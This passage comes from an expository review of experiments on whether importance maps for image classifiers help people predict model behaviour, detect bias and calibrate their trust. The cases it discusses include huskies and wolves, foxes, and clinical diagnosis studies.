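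The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the network. Before each prediction, participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned colour or the background. The researchers conclude that maps helped people learn which features the network was sensitive to, but they didn't check whether it relied on the features people named. The result therefore shows mainly that maps direct attention to parts of the animal, which could mislead people if the network relies more on the picture's overall contrast or lighting.

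People can know that a horse's legs matter to the classifier without knowing how far the score will fall when a fence hides the legs. The participants seem to have sensed this, because those with maps were no more confident in their predictions than those without.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a broader version of the prediction test, with three tasks and six attribution methods. About 240 people took part in each task, divided into eight groups. Six groups each saw maps from a different method, and a baseline group saw none. A control group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new ones.

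For the first task, the researchers trained Inception on photographs of huskies and wolves with the same kind of background bias as in the 2016 experiment. The second task used a classifier of leaves from two plant families, which they chose because overall leaf shape doesn't distinguish them. In the third, participants predicted when a standard ImageNet network would confuse kit foxes and red foxes, which it often did.

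The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement on the baseline.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Made without the classifier (control) | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
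| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Hiding patches | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The husky result is better evidence than the 2016 experiment because different people saw the photographs with and without maps, so a second look cannot explain the improvement. The control group rules out the possibility that any map would have helped by making people pay closer attention. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their evidence is weak because the control group did slightly better than the baseline group on leaves, and they report no significance test for the difference.

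With leaves, people learned much of the classifier's behaviour from the examples alone, and the best maps added about ten percentage points. Plain gradient maps, which had helped least with huskies and wolves, were among the best here. The researchers suggest that these speckled maps are hard to read when the cue is a large area of background, but suit fine details such as the veins or edge of a leaf. Grad-CAM and patch-hiding produce coarser maps, which suit large areas such as snow better than veins. Developers who don't yet know the cue can't choose a method to fit it, but SmoothGrad helped significantly in both tasks.

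No method helped significantly with the foxes. Grad-CAM, the best method for huskies and wolves, had the lowest average of all.

### The right place is not enough

Colin and colleagues first considered whether the fox maps were less faithful. They measured faithfulness by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the class score fell. The fox maps were no worse by this measure, and in the other two tasks some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The visual complexity of the maps, estimated from how well they compressed as JPEG files, did not explain the failure either.

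They then compared the highlighted regions of the two classes. The maps helped less when the regions looked more similar, and the fox regions looked very similar. They attribute this to maps showing where the evidence is but not how the classifier uses it.

Suppose a classifier separates the two foxes only by the size of their ears. Let $e(x)$ be the ear size in picture $x$ and $t$ the size at which the decision changes, so that the scores are

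$$S_{\text{kit}}(x)=e(x)-t,\qquad S_{\text{red}}(x)=t-e(x).$$

The gradients of these scores are $\nabla e(x)$ and $-\nabla e(x)$. A gradient map normally shows only absolute values, and

$$\big|\nabla S_{\text{kit}}(x)\big|=\big|\nabla S_{\text{red}}(x)\big|.$$

The map for "kit fox" is therefore identical to the map for "red fox". Both are faithful and mark the ears, but neither shows whether large ears count for or against a kit fox. Maps with positive and negative values would differ between the two classes, but the signs would show only whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score.

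With huskies and wolves, people could work out for themselves what the map left out. Once it had drawn their attention to the background, they could see that some backgrounds were snow and others grass. But someone looking at the ears of two similar foxes may not notice any difference.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but it comes from only three tasks, which differ in other ways. The fox task was also about the network's confusions, which may not follow any rule a person could learn from 15 examples. If they don't, a better explanation wouldn't have helped much either.

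Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by making up both the data and the rule. Their participants saw wavy curves instead of photographs. The researchers added a peak to each class A curve and a valley to each class B curve, at a random position among natural ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the stretch on which the simulated classifier based its decision, without showing whether it held a peak or a valley. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more. The heatmaps stayed visible, but their position did not reveal the class. The researchers made some heatmaps less correct by shifting the highlight sideways.

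| Overlap of highlight with the decisive stretch | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the heatmaps were almost useless once the overlap fell to 70%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. These results suggest that faithfulness matters to users, at least when it drops far enough. Colin and colleagues may have missed this because their methods also differed in appearance and detail, whereas Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlight.

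Even with perfectly placed heatmaps and feedback on 20 examples, only 14 of 51 participants could state the classifier's simple rule. Some predicted very well, while others stayed close to chance. It's hard to know how far this applies to photographs, where people can often recognise what a highlighted patch contains. The curves had no familiar content, so they seem most similar to cases like the foxes, or medical images seen by a layperson.

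### Guessing the wrong label

People may want an explanation most when a classifier makes a mistake. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had labelled wrongly. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options, where the other four were random ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph, one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction.

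Workers with maps chose the right option 73% of the time, compared with 81% for workers without maps. In this first experiment, the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang therefore ran a second experiment with separate groups of workers and the same 200 new photographs in both conditions. Workers chose correctly 63% of the time with maps and 73% without ($p<0.01$).

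The researchers had also sorted the photographs by the likely cause of the mistake. In the second experiment, maps lowered people's accuracy from 84% to 66% when the wrong class looked similar to the right one, which fits the explanation for the foxes. But accuracy also fell, from 59% to 41%, when the classifier had apparently relied on the surroundings, which is the kind of mistake a map ought to be most useful for. In one such case, the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain in the picture.

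The design of the task may explain the difference. Someone who sees a bathroom and five options, four of them random, can choose "shower curtain" by common sense. Five maps with scattered highlights may distract them from the scene as a whole. The workers also could not study the classifier's behaviour on other images, so the experiment tested whether maps explain a single mistake, not whether people can learn a rule from them. Only 18 photographs in the second experiment showed this kind of mistake, and the researchers guessed its cause by looking at the pictures. The overall result is more secure because it appeared in both experiments, and it does not support attaching maps to errors for ordinary users.

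### Müller's review of 68 studies

To look for a pattern in results like these, Müller searched four databases in February 2024 and found 68 studies in 52 publications. To qualify, a study had to use real attribution methods on real deep networks for images, measure people's performance, and compare the maps with something else. She did not exclude studies for weak methods, and only 36 of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of performance.

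She mainly divides the studies by whether the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting a bias, or about the image, such as naming a bird or finding a tumour. Thirty-seven studies had tasks of the first kind, 27 had tasks of the second, and four included both. Of the 47 studies that compared results with and without maps, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm.

These numbers add up to more than 47 because Müller counted a study under each outcome it reported. For example, she counted a study twice if maps helped overall but did harm in one condition. She warns against reading too much into the percentages, because they don't reflect how large or consistent the effects were. An average over all the studies would be just as misleading, because it would mix tasks where a cue's location gives away the answer with tasks where it doesn't.

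Maps were most consistently useful for detecting biases. They also helped people learn how a classifier correctly tells similar classes apart, but not why it confuses them. No study in which people predicted the classifier's output found a consistent benefit. In tasks about the image, maps had no convincing benefit for ordinary classification, whether easy or difficult, but they did help people learn new categories.

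Müller concludes that maps help when a task depends on knowing where something is. This fits most of the evidence, but she worked out what each task required from the same studies whose results she wanted to explain. The difference between tasks about the AI and tasks about the image can also be small, as she acknowledges. For example, deciding whether a word fits a picture counts as a task about the image, but deciding whether to accept the same word as an AI's prediction counts as a task about the AI.

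One result in Müller's review fits her explanation badly. She suggests that maps help people understand mistakes caused by spurious correlations but not mistakes caused by similar-looking classes. Shen and Huang found that maps did harm in both cases. New experiments that change only what a task requires, as she recommends, would test her explanation better than more reviews of existing experiments.

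### Adding concepts to maps

If maps fail because they show only a place, it should help to show what the classifier has detected there. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, do this with concepts, which are visual patterns that recur across many pictures. They cut pictures that the classifier assigns to one class into crops, and record the network's internal activations for each crop in a table $A$. They then approximate this table by a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries,

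$$A\approx UW^{T}.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. For each concept, the user sees the crops in which it is strongest, an estimate of how much it matters for the class, and a map of where it occurs in the picture.

The CRAFT paper gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary map highlighted part of the picture but did not explain the mistake. CRAFT identified two concepts, which the researchers named dirt and ski pants. Both are common in pictures of shovels, the ski pants because people often wear them to clear snow. The explanation makes sense, but the names are the researchers' interpretation of some image crops.

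Fel and colleagues tested concept-based explanations on the three prediction tasks from the earlier experiment and found a significant improvement in two of them. In Müller's review, maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation, though she points out that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method.

More recent work gives reasons for caution about concepts. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) notes that most of what is known about how people interpret concepts comes from concrete categories, such as birds with a particular beak, and not from abstract ones, such as a dangerous railway scene. In the experiment in *When more precision is worse* (2026), people's evaluations of an AI hardly depended on whether its concepts appeared to include the background of the scene. Concepts may therefore not help people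 notice when a classifier relies on the background, as the snow detector did.

Some newer studies also don't test prediction. For *ConEx* (2026), which combines maps with concepts, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five sets of examples and described the concepts they recognised. This tests whether people see the same thing in a concept, but a person could do it perfectly and still not know which class the classifier will choose for the next picture.

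## How maps change users' trust and agreement

An importance map can convince someone to accept a classifier's answer without giving them a good reason to. It gives them a good reason only if it would probably have looked less convincing had the answer been wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to provide such reasons, but they also noted that explanations can make people more willing to accept film recommendations, which is much easier to achieve.

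"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested explanations on simulated users. A random quarter of the features used by product-review classifiers were labelled untrustworthy, and a prediction was defined as deserving trust if removing those features left it unchanged. The simulated users recognised and discounted every untrustworthy feature in an explanation. They judged which predictions to trust better with LIME than with any of three other methods. The explanations therefore contained useful information, but a real person looking at a photograph doesn't get a list of features to distrust.

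### A reasonable mistake

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that the fretboard map described earlier increases trust in Inception, even though the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. There is a good case for this claim. Teachers give marks for working because a pupil who makes a small slip in a sound method will probably get the next problem right. Suppose that someone has just seen a network make a mistake and thinks it equally likely that the network is sound or unsound. Suppose also that a sensible map accompanies 80% of the mistakes of sound networks and 40% of the mistakes of unsound ones (invented numbers). If the map is sensible, the probability that the network is sound rises to

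$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}\approx0.67 .$$

If unsound networks produced sensible maps as often as sound ones, the probability would stay at 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure either rate or test whether the guitar map raised anyone's trust. Acoustic guitars also have fretboards, so the map is some evidence that Inception can find a guitar, but not that it can tell an electric guitar from an acoustic one.

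The claim is about trust in the network in general rather than in this prediction. A viewer who can see that the guitar is acoustic will reject the label whatever the map looks like, but someone who can't tell the difference may take the same map as a reason to accept it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that some of an ImageNet network's odd mistakes "seem justifiable" once the viewer sees a map for the wrong label. That may reassure a developer who knows the right label, but it could lead a user who doesn't to accept the wrong one.

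### When more agreement helps

A map can increase agreement by highlighting the object in the picture. The viewer concludes that the classifier used the right part of the picture, and that its answer is therefore right. But a classifier can use a dog's face and still get the breed wrong.

A map can highlight an object that the network has failed to recognise. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog too slightly for people to see, and the network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the dog and the cat. The researchers presented this as a strength of Grad-CAM, but someone who saw only the "boxer" map would not suspect that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

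Whether more agreement is good depends on how often the classifier is right. In a task with two classes, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction automatically gives the right answer. If the classifier is right with probability $p$, and a person agrees with a share $a_R$ of its right predictions and $a_W$ of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy is

$$J=p\,a_R+(1-p)(1-a_W).$$

The table uses invented agreement rates.

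| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right predictions | 85% | 92% |
| Agreement with wrong predictions | 30% | 45% |
| Joint accuracy if the classifier is right 80% of the time | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| Joint accuracy if the classifier is right 60% of the time | 79.0% | 77.2% |

The maps change people's behaviour in the same way in both cases, but they help with the better classifier and do harm with the worse one. At the break-even point, the gain on right predictions equals the loss on wrong ones, so $0.07\,p=0.15\,(1-p)$ and

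$$p^*=\frac{0.15}{0.07+0.15}\approx0.68 .$$

Maps with these effects raise joint accuracy only if the classifier is right more than about 68% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises to $0.45/0.52$, or about 87%, so maps would do more harm than good even with the classifier that is right 80% of the time.

Joint accuracy can rise without people getting better at judging predictions. In this example, the gap between how often people agree with right predictions and how often they agree with wrong ones shrinks from 55 to 47 percentage points, so they distinguish the two less well than before. Joint accuracy rises with the better classifier only because people agree with it more often and it is usually right. Telling them its accuracy might have had the same effect.

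### Two networks with the same answers

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether maps help people trust the better of two networks. VGG-16 scored 79.09 on a standard measure of classification quality, and AlexNet 69.20. Using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the researchers showed 54 crowd workers a map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable. The scale ran from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

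The study had no group without maps, but such a group should have averaged about zero, because the networks' predictions were identical and their order was random. The maps evidently influenced the workers in the right direction.

It is less clear that the workers recognised better reasoning. In the weight-scrambling test described earlier, Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the network lost what it had learned, yet workers shown this method's maps gave VGG-16 a score of 1.00. They may partly have preferred the look of its maps. The study compared only one pair of networks, so the better one may have had the more attractive maps by chance. A stronger test would use many pairs, including some where the worse network had the neater maps.

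### Good, faulty and random maps

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, kept the predictions the same and changed only the maps. They asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs, and randomly assigned each worker to one version of the task. This design separates the effect of a map from the effect of a prediction unusually well, although the task was to estimate a number rather than choose a class.

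One group saw only the photographs, and another also saw a model's estimates. Three more groups saw the same estimates, each with a different kind of map. The good maps were made by applying Integrated Gradients to the model that produced the estimates. The faulty maps came from another model, trained on pictures in which background brightness correlated with age. The random maps highlighted an area near the edge of the picture, away from the face.

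| What people saw | Mean error of their guesses, in years | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Photograph and estimate | 8.4 | – |
| The same, with good maps | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same, with faulty maps | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same, with random maps | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's estimates made people's guesses more accurate, but adding maps made no significant further difference. The researchers also measured trust by how close each guess was to the model's estimate, and found that none of the maps, even the random ones, had a significant effect. When participants rated how understandable and reasonable the maps were, maps that ignored the face scored only a little lower than good ones. One participant who saw random maps noticed that the model seemed poor at recognising faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with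 it".

Accepting the estimates despite a bad map was sensible in this experiment, because the estimates came from the good model and rejecting them would have made participants' guesses worse. But participants couldn't have known that the map didn't belong to that model. If a real model had relied on the wall behind people's heads, participants would have ignored a useful warning.

The result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The confidence intervals allowed for good maps bringing guesses as much as 1.08 years closer to the estimate, and for random maps moving them as much as 1.48 years further away. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size would matter. When they described the model as a fallible teammate called Pat and showed no maps, the mean error was 8.0 years, the same as with good maps.

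### Accepting and rejecting labels

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 lay people decide whether a network's labels were right. About half of them judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged breeds of dog. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Most also saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM map,
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which looks for a small area that gives the class a high score,
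- a map of the most eye-catching object, made without the network, or
- three similar training photographs from the predicted class.

People could only accept or reject the label, so the formula for joint accuracy applies directly. The table shows the percentage of labels they accepted, excluding photographs the researchers had altered.

| Explanation | ImageNet, right labels | ImageNet, wrong labels | Dogs, right labels | Dogs, wrong labels |
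|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 39.2 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| Map made without the network | 83.8 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 53.8 |
| Similar photographs | 89.3 | 36.7 | 79.6 | 67.0 |

For dogs, Extremal Perturbation raised acceptance of right labels by 3.9 percentage points and of wrong ones by 9.2, so its break-even point is about 70%, close to the one in the invented example. For Grad-CAM, the changes were 2.7 and 2.2 points, and the break-even point is about 45%. These figures are rough because the researchers deliberately included more photographs where the network's confidence was misleading than people would see in ordinary use.

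Those photographs still matter because a confident mistake is hard to notice. When the network was at least 80% confident in a wrong breed, people without maps rejected the label 25.9% of the time. The rate was 19.6% with Grad-CAM maps and 15.2% with Extremal Perturbation maps.

Nguyen and colleagues also included photographs with invisible changes that made the network fail. Across all the dog pictures, people made the right decision 61.7% of the time without an explanation, 60.6% with Grad-CAM and 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation. Only the drop for Extremal Perturbation was significant. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 72.4%, 72.6% and 73.9%.

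To estimate performance in ordinary use, the researchers reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the real mix of easy and hard cases. On ImageNet, people's accuracy was 84.8% without explanations and up to 88.8% with a map. For dogs, people did worse, with or without maps, than an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the network's confidence was at least 50%. The rule was right 81.1% of the time.

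On dogs, people did worse than the rule even without maps, so the paper's conclusion that maps hurt performance compared with the network alone is misleading. Much of the loss came from letting people who didn't know the breeds overrule the network. A map can highlight a dog's head, but it doesn't show how the breeds differ. Most people already know what a guitar or a bathroom looks like, which probably explains the better ImageNet results.

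### Believing wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, found even less difference between how often people believed right and wrong predictions. They ran 19 studies of several kinds of visual explanation, each with 50 crowd workers. In one task, workers saw a photograph with a map for the network's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions about bird species and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, they believed 70.8% of the right predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

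At those rates, if the network was right about more than 54% of the birds, the workers would have judged more predictions correctly by believing all of them. *HIVE* attributes the results to confirmation bias and concludes that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. But every group saw maps, because the workers weren't given class names and would otherwise have had no basis for judging. The experiment therefore cannot show that the maps increased belief, and people may lean towards "right" when unsure. It does show that the maps gave them little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which can give unreliable answers.

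In a harder task, workers saw maps for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right. For birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. For those wrong predictions, they identified the class the network had predicted 53.6% of the time. They could often tell which class the network had predicted, but not whether the prediction was correct.

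These studies only weakly support the idea that people agree because the map highlights the object. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between workers' confidence in a prediction and how well the map located the object. For correct labels, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between localisation and acceptance.

The mere presence of an explanation may reassure people. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged the size of a model's errors with the help of written explanations. Their average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with one written for a different case. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The increase from the mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.051$), and text may work differently from pictures. Explanations also don't always reassure people. Maps for dog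 images that were made without the network lowered acceptance, and Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to the maps' poor quality.

### Trust ratings and reliance

Many experiments still measure trust with a questionnaire. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated their agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating shows that a map is persuasive, but researchers also have to compare the ratings with the classifier's mistakes to know whether the trust is warranted.

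Trust ratings predict behaviour to some extent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from an AI's advice. The more people said they trusted the AI, the more often they switched to its answer, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 across several tasks. But people who trust the AI more don't necessarily switch in the right cases.

Agreement doesn't always show reliance, because someone who agrees with a classifier may have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore describes a measure that uses the person's answers before and after the advice. The measure counts a case as overreliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists several other measures of behaviour, including how often people agree with the AI and how often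 they switch to its answer.

A simpler approach is to calculate people's error rates separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants from an online recruitment platform judged 40 X-rays with AI suggestions, which were right for 28 X-rays and wrong for 12. The study defines overreliance as the share of final decisions that were wrong when the AI was wrong, and underreliance as the share that were wrong when the AI was right. By these definitions, the maps in the invented two-class example raise overreliance from 30% to 45% and lower underreliance from 15% to 8%.

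*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) compared the two kinds of measurement in an experiment on an emotion classifier. Some participants saw LIME, SHAP or saliency maps, others saw explanations based on facial action units (named muscle movements such as raising an eyebrow), and the rest formed a control group. For each picture, participants guessed the emotion and the classifier's answer. The researchers counted trust as appropriate if the two guesses matched when the classifier was right and differed when it was wrong.

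Visual explanations based on action units produced more appropriate trust than the three kinds of map or the control condition. The questionnaires on trust and satisfaction showed no significant differences, so a study that used only questionnaires would not have found this effect. The behavioural score is also imperfect, because when the classifier is right, a participant who misreads the face and expects the classifier to make the same mistake still gets credit for appropriate trust.

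### Maps offered as proof

Maps can be made to look reassuring even when the classifier is faulty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites research in which imperceptible changes to an image altered the map.

A company selling a classifier has a reason to supply maps whether or not they help. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that buyers might accept a considerably less accurate model if it came with explanations.

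Buyers should therefore treat a seller's maps as illustrations, not as proof that the classifier works. The seller chooses the pictures and the attribution method, and even an honest seller will tend to pick clear examples. Error rates on the buyer's own images are much better evidence. If staff will see maps in daily use, the buyer should also run a trial in which some staff work without maps, and include images that the classifier is known to get wrong.

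### When maps lower misplaced trust

Maps can also make people more sceptical when they should be, as may have happened with the students who stopped trusting the husky classifier. According to Müller, maps usually helped people judge the AI only when its prediction was wrong, and usually helped them judge the image only when the prediction was right. The second result is what we would expect if maps mainly increased agreement with the AI.

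A map can help people reject a wrong answer if it shows them something they can check. A 2023 review by Fok and Weld, cited by Müller, suggests that explanations help only to the extent that they let users verify the AI's answer. If a map for the answer "wolf" highlights snow, anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but most people can't verify a dog's breed by looking at a highlighted head. Clinicians reading scans differ because they know more about what the highlighted area should look like.

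*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes an easily checked task, in which a system answers questions about documents and highlights its evidence on the page. In the researchers' test of their own system, participants reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones and could often find the correct answer from the highlighting alone. They also said they would double-check an answer even if the evidence looked strong, although people don't always do what they say they will.

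Lower trust can be misplaced too. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied classifiers that first detect named concepts and then use them to predict a class. When the prediction was right but some of the displayed concepts were wrong, people were less likely to follow it. The odds ratio was 0.72, so one visible error would lower the chance of someone following a right prediction from 80% to about 74%. The analysis was exploratory and the effect was small. A map with a stray bright patch in the background could also make people less likely to follow a right prediction. If the classifier is usually right, even a slight drop in agreement with its right predictions can lose more correct decisions than people gain by catching its mistakes.

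## What maps do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians can check a map better than most users because they know what the highlighted area should look like. They also make the final diagnosis, so a classifier's mistake normally affects the patient only if a clinician accepts it. This makes medicine a good place to test whether maps help people decide when to trust a prediction. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), notes that regulatory guidance has called for explanations to limit the harm from a model's errors.

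Clinicians also want something different from what developers want. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, they emphasise the clinical relevance of a model's output rather than how the model works. A doctor has to decide whether the prediction for a particular patient is right.

### Separating the map from the prediction

To measure what maps add, researchers have to compare clinicians who see predictions and maps with clinicians who see only the predictions. If the comparison group has no AI at all, researchers can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the predictions.

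*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours called gliomas on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons worked first alone, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with predictions and maps.

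Accuracy rose by 6.0 percentage points between the first figure and the last, but 5.2 of those points came with the predictions, so it would be misleading to credit the whole gain to "explainable AI". The further 0.8 points, which came with the maps, were not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon graded every scan, 0.8 points is seven gradings out of 875. The maps did lead neurosurgeons to change some gradings, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

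### Good and biased predictions

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

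Participants judged two cases without AI as a baseline, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments, so tossing a coin for each disease would give about 50%.

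Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced this loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference or made things slightly worse. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is slightly too strong, because the interval includes an improvement of 7.2 points, which would have recovered more than half of the loss. Even with that improvement, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than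 with no AI, so the explanations were not an adequate safeguard.

With the standard model, it is also unclear whether explanations helped. Clinicians gained 1.5 points more with explanations than without, but the two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose a hospital's AI behaves like the biased model in a share $b$ of cases and like the standard model in the rest. Without explanations, the AI's benefit to clinicians equals its harm when $2.9\,(1-b)=11.3\,b$, or at $b\approx20\%$. With explanations, the same calculation gives about 33%. If the small differences in the table are real, explanations would let a hospital tolerate a somewhat worse AI, but the study was not precise enough to establish this.

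The participants were also mostly generalists, who may find it harder than radiologists to judge whether a highlighted part of an X-ray is relevant. They judged written cases rather than treating patients. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools for explaining a model's specific decisions in terms clinicians can understand.

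### Adding words to the highlighted region

Researchers led from the German Cancer Research Center have tried to build an explainable AI tool for diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can look like a harmless mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) argue that doctors fill in what a map leaves out. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume, perhaps wrongly, that the classifier used that feature.

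Their classifier therefore reports the characteristics it detects. Fourteen dermatologists went through 3,611 images with known diagnoses. From a fixed list, they chose the characteristics that supported each diagnosis, such as "grey patterns" or "thick reticular or branched lines", and marked where they were. The classifier learned to predict these characteristics, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that point to melanoma.

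Training also pushed the classifier's Grad-CAM maps towards the regions that the dermatologists had marked. For $N$ images and $C$ characteristics, the researchers added the penalty

$$L_A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{2A_{i,c}H_{i,c}}{A_{i,c}+H_{i,c}}\right),$$

where $A_{i,c}$ is the map for characteristic $c$ in image $i$ and $H_{i,c}$ is the region that the dermatologists marked. The fraction measures overlap, so the penalty is small when the two coincide. The researchers gave it ten times the weight of the ordinary training error.

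On average, the resulting maps were 35.9 times as bright inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for a network trained only on diagnoses. This is some reassurance that the classifier ignores rulers and pen marks on the skin. But because the classifier was trained to produce maps that look right to a dermatologist, a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that a particular diagnosis is correct.

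The researchers outlined the regions because the dermatologists they consulted complained that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion. Beside the outlines, the system listed the characteristics it had found and whether the evidence for them was strong or weak.

In a test of the system, 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists or trainees, diagnosed 15 images each in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the classifier's diagnoses in the second, and saw its explanations as well in the third. Balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnoses. With explanations it was 73.2%, but this further increase was not significant ($p=0.34$).

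Explanations had a clearer effect on how participants felt, raising confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and trust in the classifier by about 18%. Their trust did not depend on whether the classifier had signalled doubt, averaging 6.95 out of 10 when it reported strong evidence and 6.96 when it did not. If the explanations had helped participants adjust their trust from case to case, the second figure would probably have been lower.

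Participants' agreement with the classifier also rose, from 77.1% to 79.5% of cases. When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this could be chance ($p=0.126$). The classifier was right about 81% of the time on the test images, so participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every diagnosis. That figure also implies that agreement with its right answers rose from roughly 80% to 82%. The extra wrong answers that participants accepted would have cancelled more than half of the benefit of accepting more right ones.

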